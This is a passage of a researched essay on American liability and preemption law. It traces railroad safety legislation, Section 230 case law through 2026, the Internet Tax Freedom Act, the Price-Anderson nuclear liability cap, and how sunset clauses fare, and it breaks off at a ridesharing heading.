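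Railroads were much slower to fit automatic couplers to freight trains. The industry's Master Car Builders' Association had approved a standard design, but in 1888 fewer than a tenth of the country's nearly one million freight cars had safety couplers, according to Invention & Technology's *The Strongest Handshake In The World*. Freight cars traveled over many companies' lines, so a railroad that bought new couplers gained little until the others did too. The fellow-servant rule and related legal rules also kept the cost of injuries low for railroads. Connecticut, Massachusetts and a few other states passed coupler laws in the 1880s, but they had little effect.

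Lorenzo Coffin, an Iowa farmer, took up the problem as his cause in the 1870s and became a state railroad commissioner in 1883. He pressed the industry to test air brakes on long freight trains. In an 1887 trial near Burlington, Iowa, a 50-car train going downhill at 40 miles an hour stopped within 500 feet. Coffin then drafted a safety law for Iowa, which the legislature passed in 1890 and the railroads ignored. State railroad commissioners from around the country had already asked the ICC in 1889 to take up couplers and brakes, since a single state could do little about cars that crossed its borders.

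Accounts differ on how much the unions helped. Invention & Technology calls them surprisingly passive. The engineers' union, now called BLET, describes itself as the leading advocate for railroad safety. It gives 5,623 railroad deaths and 20,445 injuries for the ten years from 1883 to 1892, which must be a partial count, since the ICC recorded nearly as many injuries in one year. Williams-Searle has better evidence of union influence, a petition that the trainmen's union sent to the ICC. He credits the petition with helping to win over President Benjamin Harrison, who told Congress that railroad workers faced dangers as great as a soldier's in wartime. The unions used this comparison constantly. The ICC could not control rates, but it did affect safety by publishing annual casualty figures that made the comparison more convincing.

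A first bill failed in Congress in 1891. A second became the Safety Appliance Act, which Harrison signed on March 2, 1893. It required air brakes and couplers that locked automatically on impact. Under Section 8, workers did not assume the risk of using equipment that violated the act. Without that section, Williams-Searle notes, a company could have delayed installing the equipment and told injured workers that they had accepted the danger.

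The railroads had almost five years to comply, until January 1898. The ICC then extended the deadline by two years, and later to August 1900. The railroads had about a million cars to refit, and a financial panic had bankrupted many of them in 1893, so the delays are weaker evidence of industry's overwhelming power than Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2022) suggests. Men went on coupling cars by hand during the delays, and some were killed.

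American Heritage reports that casualties among trainmen fell 60 percent the year after the act. If so, the act can hardly have been the cause, because its main requirements had not yet taken effect. ICC statistics support a slower improvement. Between 1893 and 1902, deaths in coupling accidents fell by more than half and injuries by roughly three-quarters, even though the workforce grew.

The courts nearly weakened the law at the start. On August 5, 1900, days after the final deadline, a brakeman named Johnson lost a hand in Utah while trying to join a locomotive to a dining car. Both had automatic couplers, but the two types would not connect. A federal appeals court ruled that the railroad had complied. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in 1904 because Congress had wanted to keep workers from going between the cars.

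### Employers' liability

Railroad work as a whole remained very dangerous. Futhey (2008), then president of a rail union, reports that 4,353 railroad workers were killed and 62,689 injured in the year before Congress changed the liability rules. Both totals were far higher than in 1889, though railroads also employed many more workers.

Congress first tried to abolish the fellow-servant rule for railroads in 1906. The act covered every employee of an interstate railroad, even those whose work had nothing to do with interstate commerce, so the U.S. Supreme Court struck it down in the *Employers' Liability Cases* in January 1908. President Theodore Roosevelt backed a narrower version, and the Federal Employers' Liability Act (FELA) became law that April 22. It ended the fellow-servant rule for railroad workers in interstate commerce, 66 years after *Farwell*. It also replaced contributory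 negligence with a comparative rule, under which a jury reduces a worker's damages according to his share of the fault.

Assumption of risk survived in many cases until Congress abolished it in 1939. By then most other workers had workers' compensation, which pays fixed amounts without proof of fault. Railroad workers kept the right to a jury trial, and Williams-Searle argues that they felt standard prices for lost limbs treated them like machine parts. At first the companies also preferred FELA, because they trusted the courts. After workers began winning regularly, the railroads asked for workers' compensation, but Congress never granted it.

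### What is left

The Staggers Act of 1980 largely deregulated railroads and gave them back most of their freedom to set rates, after decades in which trucks took much of their traffic. The Competitive Enterprise Institute blames regulation for nearly ruining the industry. Railroads must still carry freight on reasonable request, and FELA and the federal equipment rules remain in force.

Federal law now protects railroads from many state rules as well. In 1926 the Supreme Court struck down Georgia and Wisconsin laws that required cab curtains and safer fireboxes on locomotives. No federal rule covered either item, but the Court held that Congress had put the whole subject of locomotive equipment under the ICC. Railroads could then use the federal safety laws that unions had lobbied for to challenge state rules.

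Under the Federal Railroad Safety Act of 1970, a state may regulate a safety matter until federal regulators cover it. After that, it may keep a stricter rule only if the rule addresses an essentially local hazard, is compatible with federal law and does not unreasonably burden interstate commerce. A 1995 law replaced the ICC with the Surface Transportation Board and gave the board exclusive jurisdiction over rail transportation. Ohio's supreme court held in 2022 that federal law overrode a state limit on how long a stopped train could block a road.

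This kind of preemption can also shield companies from liability. In 2002 a derailment released a cloud of ammonia over Minot, North Dakota, and federal courts dismissed residents' lawsuits because federal track standards had displaced the state law on which the suits were based. Congress amended the statute in 2007 to allow such suits against a railroad that breaks a federal standard or its own safety plan.

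## Section 230 and how courts widened it

Like the federal track standards in the Minot case, Section 230 overrides state law and keeps injured people from suing, but it doesn't replace state law with a federal standard. Congress passed it in 1996, partly to undo a trial judge's ruling about a message board. Over roughly the next twenty years, judges applied it to stolen photographs, recalled products and the design of dating apps. They have since narrowed that protection, mostly without Congress changing the text.

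### Two lawsuits about message boards

American libel law holds publishers to a stricter standard than distributors. A newspaper that prints a libelous letter from a reader is liable as if it had written the letter, because its editors chose to print it. A bookstore is liable for a libelous book only if it knew, or had reason to know, what was in it. In the early 1990s, it was unclear whether courts would treat online services as publishers or distributors.

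CompuServe, one of the first big online services, carried a newsletter called Rumorville. Cubby, a competitor of the newsletter, sued CompuServe over what Rumorville had written about it. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal judge in New York compared the service to a bookstore. Cubby lost because CompuServe could not examine everything it carried and had no reason to know about these statements. But a service that learned of such statements through a complaint could be liable if it did nothing. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that defends Section 230, points out that this rewarded services for not knowing what they carried.

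Prodigy, a rival service, advertised itself as family-oriented and removed posts that broke its content guidelines. In 1994 a user of its "Money Talk" board accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont and its president of fraud, and the firm sued Prodigy for libel. (The president pleaded guilty to financial crimes in 1999.) A New York trial judge ruled in 1995 that Prodigy's guidelines and deletions made it a publisher. Trying to remove some posts had therefore exposed Prodigy to liability for all of them, while a service without rules faced much less legal risk.

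### Who wanted the amendment

Christopher Cox, a Republican congressman from California, used both services and thought the Prodigy ruling would push companies to stop moderating. He and Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, wrote an amendment to reverse it. Cox (2022) recalls in *Section 230* that the two had agreed over lunch to look for a new issue on which neither party had fixed views.

Cox and Wyden were also trying to head off Senator James Exon of Nebraska, whose Communications Decency Act made it a crime to put indecent material online where minors could see it. The Senate adopted Exon's proposal by 84 votes to 16 in June 1995. The House adopted the Cox-Wyden amendment that August by 420 to 4, and nobody spoke against it. Negotiators then put both measures into the Telecommunications Act of 1996, because senators who had just voted against online pornography did not want to reverse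 themselves. The Cox-Wyden amendment became Section 230 and outlasted Exon's indecency provisions.

Goldman (2026) notes in *Reflections on Section 230’s Past, Present, and Future on Its 30th Anniversary* that internet companies were small beside the cable and telephone industries. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, is one of the section's best-known defenders. He credits AOL with a key role, partly because odd terms in the statute, such as "information content provider", match AOL's jargon. Civil-liberties lawyers and policy advocates also pushed for the protection after the Prodigy ruling, according to R Street Institute's *The Roots of Section 230 Show Why We Shouldn’t Abandon Intermediary Liability*, written by the first employee of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group.

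Goldman knows of no celebration when it passed. Internet executives were too worried about going to prison under Exon's provisions.

### What the words cover

Under subsection (c)(1), no "provider or user of an interactive computer service" may be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information "provided by another information content provider". If a diner posts a false review on Yelp, the restaurant can sue the diner but not Yelp. Subsection (c)(2), the part that responds most directly to the Prodigy ruling, protects a service that removes, in good faith, material it considers "otherwise objectionable", even if the First Amendment protects that material.

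The protection depends on who created the material. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of it, so a site that helps create a post shares responsibility for it. The protection does not cover federal criminal law or intellectual property law. The section also preempts conflicting state and local laws. Unlike the 1998 internet tax moratorium, it had no sunset clause.

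The wording of Section 230 does not settle whether a service is liable for libel it leaves up after someone complains. Under the rule in Cubby, the service would have been liable from the time of the complaint.

### How the shield grew

In April 1995, days after the Oklahoma City bombing killed 168 people, someone posted ads on AOL for T-shirts celebrating the attack. The ads told buyers to call Ken and gave the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. He received a flood of angry and threatening calls. AOL took posts down when Zeran complained, but new ones appeared. He never learned who posted the ads, and he said AOL had not kept the records that would have identified the person.

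Zeran sued AOL for responding too slowly. He argued that Section 230 only stopped courts from treating AOL as a publisher, so it could still be liable as a distributor once he had told it about the posts. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), Chief Judge Wilkinson rejected this argument for a unanimous Fourth Circuit panel, reasoning that a distributor who spreads a libel is, in law, a kind of publisher. He also thought that liability after notice would let anyone get a post removed by complaining, since deleting it would always be the safest response. Congress, he wrote, had made "a policy choice" not to deter harmful speech through lawsuits against the companies that carried it.

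The *Zeran v. AOL* decision made Section 230 so strong, and its reading of the statute has always been controversial. In FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL*, a critic argues that Judge Wilkinson went well beyond a provision meant to encourage services to screen content. The EFF's first employee calls the section a statutory equivalent of *Cubby*, which protected a service only while it had no reason to know about the defamatory material. But the statute's stated goals include both better filtering and a free market for the internet, "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". A House committee also wrote in 2002 that courts had been reading the section correctly. Justice Clarence Thomas disagreed in 2020 and suggested that Section 230 may have left distributor liability in place.

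Other courts followed *Zeran* and applied Section 230 to businesses that hardly existed in 1996. Reuters' *Judges Are No Longer Giving Tech Companies an Automatic Pass on Civil* (2016) lists several of these cases. EBay used the section to defeat a claim over an unsafe product that a seller had listed, and Amazon used it against part of a lawsuit over stolen photos. Craigslist won a case that accused it of knowingly facilitating prostitution. In each case, the company argued that a user had written the listing.

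Courts then extended the shield to some complaints about how a service worked. In 2008 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit claiming that MySpace should have checked its users' ages. The plaintiff, a 13-year-old who had told the site she was 18, said a man she met through it had assaulted her. In 2019 another appeals court ruled against Matthew Herrick, whose former boyfriend had set up fake profiles of him on the dating app Grindr. More than a thousand men responded, many by turning up at his home or workplace. Herrick said the app was a defective product because it had no way to block the impersonator. The court said his injuries came from what another user had posted.

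### The copyright rule of 1998

Section 230 left out intellectual property, so a site could still be liable for a user's pirated film. Before 1998, copyright owners could cite a site's moderation as evidence that it controlled what its users posted, much as the plaintiff in the Prodigy case had. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act addressed this with a safe harbor, now Section 512 of the copyright law.

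If a site removes a copy after the copyright owner complains, the user can object, and the site may then restore it unless the owner sues. The site must also have a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts. It has no general duty to search for pirated material, but it loses the protection if it knows about a particular pirated copy and leaves it up.

Under a similar rule for libel, AOL would have had to remove the post after Zeran's first complaint or risk paying damages. This would have given him only limited help, because AOL did remove posts and the impostor kept writing new ones. Wilkinson's objection also applies to Section 512, since a site that wants to avoid liability will remove a clip even when the complaint is wrong. Film studios and record companies still got a remedy that people in Zeran's position did not.

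### The case for the shield

Goldman and Mike Masnick of Techdirt think Section 230's main benefit is that judges can dismiss weak cases early. The prospect of early dismissal also discourages many people from filing them. Cato cites a 2019 estimate by Engine, a group that represents startups, that an early motion to dismiss usually costs $15,000 to $40,000. Litigating past that stage can cost hundreds of thousands. A large company can pay that many times over, but a small forum may have to settle a case it would have won.

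The speech argument for Section 230 is that without it, a site would have good reason to delete any post that might bring a lawsuit, because it earns almost nothing from any single post. A user who wanted to accuse a powerful person of fraud, as the Prodigy user did, would have trouble finding a site to host the accusation. Some claims against sites would fail even without Section 230. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled for Twitter, without relying on the section, in a suit by the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack. It held that failing to remove enough terrorist content did not amount to knowingly helping with the attack.

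### The case against it

Critics reply that people who suffer real harm often get no compensation. A victim can sue the person who wrote the post, but that person may be anonymous, abroad or penniless. The company may be the only party able to stop the harm, yet under *Zeran* it is not liable even after it learns of the harm. Leslie Roussell, a Mississippi lawyer who lost a case over a recalled product sold on eBay, told Reuters that speech that harms other people is no longer free speech. Elizabeth Brancart, who had defeated a Section 230 defense, said she felt as if it were 1890 and "we're protecting the railroads". The comparison fits railroad workers, who in 1890 still bore most of the cost of their own injuries.

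The worst cases involved Backpage, a classified-advertising site whose adult section carried ads for trafficked children. In 2012 three teenage girls sued the company, saying they had been raped after being advertised on the site. Washington State's supreme court let their case proceed in 2015 because they claimed that the site's posting rules taught pimps how to avoid detection. The following year, a federal appeals court in Boston rejected a similar suit by other victims. Cox concedes that some courts have protected sites that seemed complicit in crime, though the statute he wrote does not protect a site that helps create illegal content.

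Cato responds that older laws were eventually enough, because later rulings found that Backpage had edited ads to hide what they were selling, and a jury convicted its owners of money laundering in 2023, eleven years after the girls sued.

### Did the shield cause the growth?

Cox told Reuters in 2016 that without Section 230 there would be no Google, Facebook, YouTube or Twitter. Cato's most direct evidence is a 2019 study by Masnick. It found that 28 percent of social media startups succeeded, compared with just under 8 percent of digital music startups, which had weaker protection from liability for copyright infringement. But music services also need licenses from a handful of record companies, whatever the liability rule, and that probably explains much of the gap.

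The success of American companies suggests that Section 230 helped, but it isn't the only thing they had in common. The EFF's first employee also credits the copyright safe harbor. YouTube's biggest legal danger in its early years was piracy, and it grew enormously under that safe harbor, which required it to take down infringing videos. Amazon and eBay both opened in 1995, the year before Section 230 became law. Goldman adds that nobody was sure how much Section 230 covered until late 1997, so investors probably weren't relying on *Zeran*'s reading of it before then.

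The evidence supports the narrower claim that the shield made it much cheaper to host what strangers write. Review sites and open forums probably gained the most. No one knows how much smaller the industry would have been if a rule like Section 512 had applied to all harmful content.

### How judges began to narrow it

Roommates.com required people looking for a shared home to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and it used the answers to match them. Fair-housing groups sued. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not protect the required questions and the matching system, because the company had helped to develop that content. The law did protect a comment box where users could write whatever they liked. Judge Alex Kozinski wrote that close cases should be decided in the website's favor, to avoid "death by ten thousand duck-bites". Without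 immunity for the questions and matching, the company had to litigate until 2012, when it won because the court decided that the housing laws did not cover the choice of a roommate.

Other plaintiffs got past Section 230 by suing over something other than a post. In 2009 the Ninth Circuit let a woman sue Yahoo for breaking an employee's promise to remove fake profiles of her, though it rejected her negligence claim. In 2016 a San Francisco judge refused to dismiss a suit against Twitter for repeatedly texting unwanted tweets to a woman with a recycled phone number. He said it did not matter who wrote the tweets, because the nuisance was Twitter's sending them. Goldman counted at least 17 rejected Section 230 defenses in just over a year.

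### FOSTA

Congress first narrowed Section 230 significantly in 2018, mainly in response to Backpage. The law, known as FOSTA, removed protection against certain claims and state prosecutions over sex trafficking and prostitution, and created a new federal crime. The Senate passed it 97 to 2. Facebook endorsed it, which fits the pattern of established firms accepting rules that smaller firms would find harder to comply with.

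Craigslist closed its personal ads within days of the Senate vote. According to Cato, other platforms removed sex education and discussions in which sex workers warned each other about dangerous clients, and some sites shut down. These reactions show what Section 230 does better than any growth figure, because sites changed their behavior as soon as they lost part of its protection.

FOSTA did little for victims by comparison. Federal agents seized Backpage without it, five days before the president signed the law. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2021 that prosecutors had used the new criminal provision only once, and Cato writes that no plaintiff has successfully used FOSTA to make a platform pay. These results may partly reflect how narrowly Congress drafted the law, and they don't prove that a better one would fail.

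### Design claims and the social media trials

Snapchat once had a filter that printed a user's speed over a photo or video. In 2017 three young men in Wisconsin died in a car crash after reaching more than 100 miles an hour, and one of them had opened the filter shortly before. Parents of the victims sued, claiming that Snap had encouraged reckless driving. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit allowed the suit because the claim treated Snap as the maker of a dangerous product and did not depend on anything another user had posted.

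In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a ten-year-old girl had died after trying a "blackout challenge" from another user's video, which TikTok's algorithm had recommended to her. The Supreme Court had recently reasoned that a platform's choices about what to show are its own expression, which the First Amendment can protect. The Third Circuit therefore concluded that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech rather than information provided by somebody else. Goldman says the ruling "functionally repealed" Section 230 in the states that court covers, because every publisher makes such choices. He may be overstating its effect, since the judges suggested that TikTok might have kept its protection if the girl had found the video by searching.

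Thousands of lawsuits now make design claims against Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube. The plaintiffs, mostly young people, school districts and governments, blame features such as autoplay and infinite scroll for addiction, depression and eating disorders. The companies deny designing their platforms to addict anyone. Goldman's objection is stronger here than in the Snapchat case, because a speed filter works without other people's content, while an endless feed would be harmless without it.

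On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the first of these cases to reach trial and awarded a young woman $6 million. Meta asked the judge to overturn the verdict under Section 230, arguing that the plaintiff was addicted to other people's content, not to the platform itself (Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). The judge refused in June, and both companies have appealed.

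The Ninth Circuit's August ruling that Section 230 gives no immunity from suit came in the federal version of these cases. Meta had asked the court to review a trial judge's refusal to dismiss them, and the panel held that the company would have to wait until after trial. The panel did not decide whether Section 230 bars the claims, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*.

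Section 230 provides that "no cause of action may be brought" under a conflicting state law, which sounds like immunity from suit. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen thought those words merely reinforced the ban on liability, since the Senate had described its changes to the House text as minor. *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (Masnick, Techdirt, 2026) cites the legal historian Jeff Kosseff, who found that negotiators added the words to stop litigation. EFF lawyer Sophia Cope adds in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026) that Meta can afford a long lawsuit but many smaller hosts cannot.

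Sixteen days after the ruling, with a trial under way, Meta agreed to pay 47 states $17 billion and add protections for children, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial over teen* (Associated Press, via PBS News, 2026). *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (Reuters, via Claims Journal, 2026) puts the value at up to $18 billion. The first school district due for trial settled with all the companies. Jury selection for a second Los Angeles trial began in late October, but Meta and then Snap settled with both teenagers, so there was no verdict.

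Plaintiffs who get past Section 230 can still lose, and some never reach a jury. In November a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts (Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*). The settlements have postponed a ruling on the main legal question, so the appeal of the March verdict is especially important.

### Congress in 2025 and 2026

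In 2025 Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires platforms to remove intimate images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. For these images only, the act rejects the *Zeran* approach and adopts something close to Section 512.

Broader bills have not become law. Members of both parties have proposed repealing Section 230 or setting an expiration date for it, and Goldman predicted in February 2026 that a repeal would pass by an overwhelming margin if either chamber voted on it. He thinks no politically powerful group still defends the section in public. But it still has organized supporters, including the digital rights group Fight for the Future, whose campaign page *Bad Internet Bills* lists more than 540,000 public actions against such proposals. A children's online safety bill passed the House in June, but a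 competing Senate measure stood in its way, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). Any bill that has not passed both chambers when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

A milder proposal, from Senator Warner's office, would deny protection for paid content and make subsection (c)(1) a defense that the company has to prove. The Ninth Circuit has now made part of this change on its own, but only for the western states.

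## Temporary exemptions that were renewed

Unlike Section 230, some exemptions began with an end date. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which Thierer has cited as a model for overriding state AI laws, originally had a three-year term. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what the nuclear industry pays after an accident, had a ten-year term. Both are still in force. Congress made the Internet Tax Freedom Act permanent in 2016 and in 2024 extended Price-Anderson to the end of 2065.

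In both cases, companies planned on the exemption continuing, so letting it expire looked like a new burden rather than the end of a temporary benefit. Congress also came to renew both exemptions by attaching them to larger bills that most members wanted to pass.

### A three-year ban on new internet taxes

The 1998 act barred taxes on internet access, meaning the monthly fee a customer pays a provider such as Comcast. It also barred "discriminatory" taxes, such as a higher sales tax on a book bought from a website than on the same book bought in a shop. Thirteen states that already taxed internet access could continue.

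A Senate committee called the ban temporary and said it would help in developing "a fair and uniform taxing scheme". The act created a commission to study the question, but its members could not reach the two-thirds majority they needed to make formal recommendations. In May 2000, with more than a year of the ban left to run, the House Judiciary Committee reported on a bill to make it permanent (*Internet Nondiscrimination Act of 2000*, 2000), but the version that reached the House floor would have added only five years. The House voted to make the ban permanent in September 2003, but the Senate had not yet scheduled a vote (Mark, *House Approves Permanent Internet Access Tax Ban*, 2003). Congress therefore kept extending the ban. The dates and changes below come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act*.

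| Year of law | New end date | How it passed and what changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | October 2001 | Part of a spending law |
| 2001 | November 2003 | Separate law, no other changes |
| 2004 | November 2007 | Separate law; covered DSL lines, left out internet telephone calls |
| 2007 | November 2014 | Separate law; states that had dropped their old taxes could not bring them back |
| 2014 | December 11, 2014 | Stopgap spending law |
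| 2014 | October 2015 | Annual spending law |
| 2015 | December 11, 2015 | Stopgap spending law |
| 2015 | December 22, 2015 | Stopgap spending law |
| 2015 | October 2016 | Annual spending law |
| 2016 | None | Trade law; older state taxes had to end by June 30, 2020 |

After 2007, a member of Congress who opposed an extension had to vote against funding the government. One of these extensions lasted eleven days. Congress passed the permanent ban as part of a trade bill. The House vote was 256 to 158, according to TechFreedom, and the Senate vote was 75 to 20, according to The Tax Adviser's *Ban on State and Local Internet Tax* (2016).

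The ban had lapsed for more than a year before the 2004 law. During that time, some states taxed DSL lines as telephone service, but most did not tax internet access. This is weak evidence of what states would have done if the ban had ended permanently, because they had good reason to expect Congress to renew it.

### Who paid for the ban

Supporters of the internet tax moratorium described letting it expire as a tax increase. In a July 2014 House debate (Congressional Record, 2014), one supporter said that taxes on communications services averaged 13.5 percent and fell hardest on poor households. The Institute for Policy Innovation's *IPI Applauds House Judiciary Committee Efforts to Make Permanent Internet Tax Moratorium* estimated that expiry would cost an average household $50 to $75 a year. The Computer & Communications Industry Association's *House Judiciary Committee Approves Permanent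 Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2014) warned of "last-minute chaos and uncertainty" as the deadline approached, and Gattuso (2014), in *Read My Bits*, cited the repeated renewals as a reason to make the moratorium permanent.

The cost to the states of the ban on taxing internet access was much easier to overlook. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Should End*, which opposed the ban, based its estimate on an average bill of about $40 a month. In Maryland, which has a 6 percent sales tax, that meant $2.40 a month for each customer but $127 million a year for the state. The total for all the states that could not tax access was almost $6.5 billion. The Congressional Research Service thought this was probably too high, because some states would have chosen not to tax access. California, for example, had passed its own ban in 1999.

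There is little evidence that the ban on internet access taxes brought many people online. The Government Accountability Office found that the taxes had no significant effect on whether households subscribed in the states that kept them. In a 2013 survey, only about 6 percent of people who did not use the internet blamed the cost of access.

According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, the ban was popular in Congress because members could take credit for protecting consumers while state officials dealt with the lost revenue. Another reason is that few businesses opposed it. The ban favored internet services over taxed rivals such as landline telephones and cable television, but the telephone and cable companies also sold internet access. In Next TV's *House Passes Permanent ITFA*, the trade groups for telephone and wireless companies praised the permanent ban. Most of the resistance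 came from state officials and from members of Congress whose states still had the older taxes.

The older state taxes on internet access were the last to end. Some of the thirteen states had repealed theirs, and by 2020 only Hawaii, New Mexico, Ohio, South Dakota, Texas and Wisconsin were left. Bloomberg Tax's *$1 Billion in Taxes on Internet Access Set to Vanish in July* (2020) reported that these states would lose nearly $1 billion in the next fiscal year, about half of it in Texas, while the pandemic was cutting their other revenue. In June 2025 Texas wrote the exemption into its own tax code, according to Deloitte's *Texas*. Even if Congress repealed the federal ban, Texas would have to pass a new law before it could tax access again.

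### The 1998 act and online advertising

The ban on discriminatory taxes attracted less attention, and state officials did not strongly object to it. In 2014, the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities was willing to accept only a temporary extension, so that Congress would have to check the ban periodically for unintended effects. The 2016 law made it permanent along with the rest.

In 2021 Maryland passed a tax on digital advertising, at rates from 2.5 to 10 percent, but left most other advertising untaxed. It first collected the tax in 2022, and Apple asked for a refund. On August 14, 2026, the Maryland Tax Court ruled for Apple in *Apple Inc. v. Comptroller of Maryland*, mainly on the basis of the 1998 act. Maryland had argued that automated advertising aimed at individual users is a new industry, unlike billboards and newspaper notices. The court answered that all advertising has the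 same purpose, to get people to do something. It suggested it might have decided differently if Maryland had taxed all advertising alike.

The tax might have failed even without the 1998 act, because the court also held that it was unconstitutional to base the rate on a company's worldwide revenue. Under that rule, a company earning $10 million from digital advertising in Maryland could owe $250,000 or $1 million depending on its sales elsewhere. According to MSLaw, the state had collected about $535.5 million by July and had not spent it. MediaPost's *Maryland Seeks To Reinstate Digital Ad Tax* (2026) reported that Maryland has appealed. Illinois, Utah and Washington have passed similar taxes that the ruling may threaten.

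Maryland also argued that Congress has no power simply to forbid states to tax. The tax court replied that Congress has full power over interstate commerce. But in 2018 the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that rested on the same power and stopped states from legalizing sports betting. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, read such precedents to mean that Congress cannot bar state laws unless it also regulates private conduct. The appeal may therefore need a better answer. One possibility is that the 1998 act gives private companies a right not to pay certain taxes, much as the 1978 airline law gave airlines a right to set their own fares.

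The 1998 act now protects a large advertising business that barely existed when Congress passed it, much as the Georgia Railroad's tax clause gave more protection as the railroad grew.

### The nuclear accident cap

In the 1950s, utilities and reactor suppliers did not want to build nuclear plants if one accident could bankrupt them, and private insurers would cover only a small part of the risk. The Price-Anderson Act capped the companies' liability to the public at $560 million per accident. Private insurance covered the first $60 million, and the federal government covered the rest.

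Congress changed this in 1975, when it renewed the act and began moving the second layer from the government to the reactor owners. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the present system, in which each plant site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If damages exceed that, the owners of all 95 large commercial reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. Together the two layers provide about $15.5 billion, and a 5 percent surcharge can raise this to about $16.3 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress would have to decide whether to pay more.

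For example, if an accident caused $5 billion of damage, the plant's insurance would pay the first $500 million. Reactor owners would split the other $4.5 billion, at about $47 million per reactor, including owners of reactors hundreds of miles away. No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so collecting the money would take two years.

The cap comes with duties that the internet tax ban never imposed. A company needs a federal license to build and run a reactor, and it must follow the safety rules of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps inspectors at the plants. After a severe release of radiation, the owners must also give up most of their legal defenses. People living near the plant could then seek payment from an existing fund, with much less dispute over whether the owner was at fault.

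Critics call the cap a subsidy, since plants would otherwise have to buy more insurance or carry more risk themselves. The 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan involved three reactors and caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The limit for a similar accident at an American site would be just under $48 billion. No American accident has gone beyond the first layer. The largest, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost about $71 million in today's money. That record supports the claim that the act has cost taxpayers little, but the cap remains untested because it would matter only in a much worse accident.

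The duties are also lighter for some new designs. A plant with six NuScale reactors, each too small to join the pool, would need a single insurance policy of at most $74 million. The government would cover damages above that, up to a total of $560 million, the same as in 1957.

### Why Congress keeps renewing the cap

An expiry would affect companies deciding whether to build new reactors, but not existing plants, which keep their cover under the act for as long as they operate. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Long-term Extension of Price-Anderson Needed to Advance Clean Energy Tech* argued that investment in new reactors depended on certainty about liability. This argument is more serious than the one about chaos in internet taxes, because a plant takes years to build and runs for decades. The long timescale also explains why the renewals got longer, from twenty years in 2005 to forty in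 2024.

Before the last renewal, Congress ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to report by the end of 2021 on whether the industry still needed the act, given the insurance market and what was known about safety. The Department of Energy's *Price Anderson Act Report to Congress* recommended continuing the act, but the department was hardly neutral, because the act also covers the contractors who run its own nuclear sites.

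According to E&E News, the 2024 extension was included in a package of six spending bills. Beyond Nuclear, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, complained in *Price-Anderson Act renewal hidden from public* that the House had voted on an earlier version without a public hearing. Because the next deadline is in 2065, Congress has given up its regular chance to ask for something in return, as it did when it renewed the act in 1975.

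### The sales tax exemption that ended

Online sellers' freedom from collecting sales tax had no end date because it rested on the Supreme Court's physical-presence rule, not on a statute. The Court kept that rule in *Quill Corp. v. North Dakota* (1992), citing the burden of complying with thousands of tax jurisdictions and the disruption to businesses that had relied on the rule since 1967. It added that Congress could change the rule. Customers still owed the tax, but few paid it.

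States spent the next two decades trying to answer the objection about complexity. In 2000 a group of them began work on a simplified system with common definitions, a single registration and software that the states paid for. More than twenty eventually joined. Physical shops also wanted change because they had to charge a tax that online competitors did not. Their trade associations lobbied for the Marketplace Fairness Act, which would have let states that simplified their taxes require large remote sellers to collect them. The Senate passed it in 2013, but the House never voted on it. Some senators wanted to make it a condition of renewing the internet tax ban, but lost that opportunity when the ban became permanent.

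Justice Anthony Kennedy invited a challenge in 2015, and South Dakota wrote a law to bring the question back to the Court. The law applied only to sellers with more than $100,000 of sales or 200 transactions a year in the state, and it did not demand back taxes. In *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (2018), the Court upheld this approach and overruled *Quill* by five votes to four. Kennedy's majority opinion cited the protection for small sellers and the state's membership in the simplified system. Chief Justice John Roberts, dissenting, thought Congress should make such a change.

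The bill the shops lobbied for did not pass, so their lobbying contributed less to this result than the states' work on simplification and the test case did. But the shops did make the exemption controversial, while the ban on access taxes never was, because few businesses lost customers because of it.

### How often sunset clauses end laws

A single renewal rate is hard to give because it depends on whether to count late renewals and laws that come back with changed terms. The longest record comes from state agencies. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, requiring its legislature to review agencies or let them close, and about three dozen states had similar laws within a few years. Legislatures renewed most of the agencies they reviewed, and those they closed were mostly small. Several states later dropped the reviews, partly because they took so much work.

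Some federal laws have expired on schedule. The 1994 ban on certain semiautomatic weapons ended in 2004, and the law providing for independent counsels to investigate senior officials ended in 1999. Most of the tax cuts passed in 2001 and 2003 also had end dates, but at the start of 2013 Congress made them permanent for all but the highest earners.

These examples suggest that renewal depends more on who would lose from a law's expiry than on the expiry clause. The weapons ban restricted an industry, which needed only to prevent a renewal vote for the ban to end. An industry that benefits from an exemption has to win that vote, but it also has the most reason to organize for it.

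## Ridesharing: new legal categories, state overrides and a ballot measure

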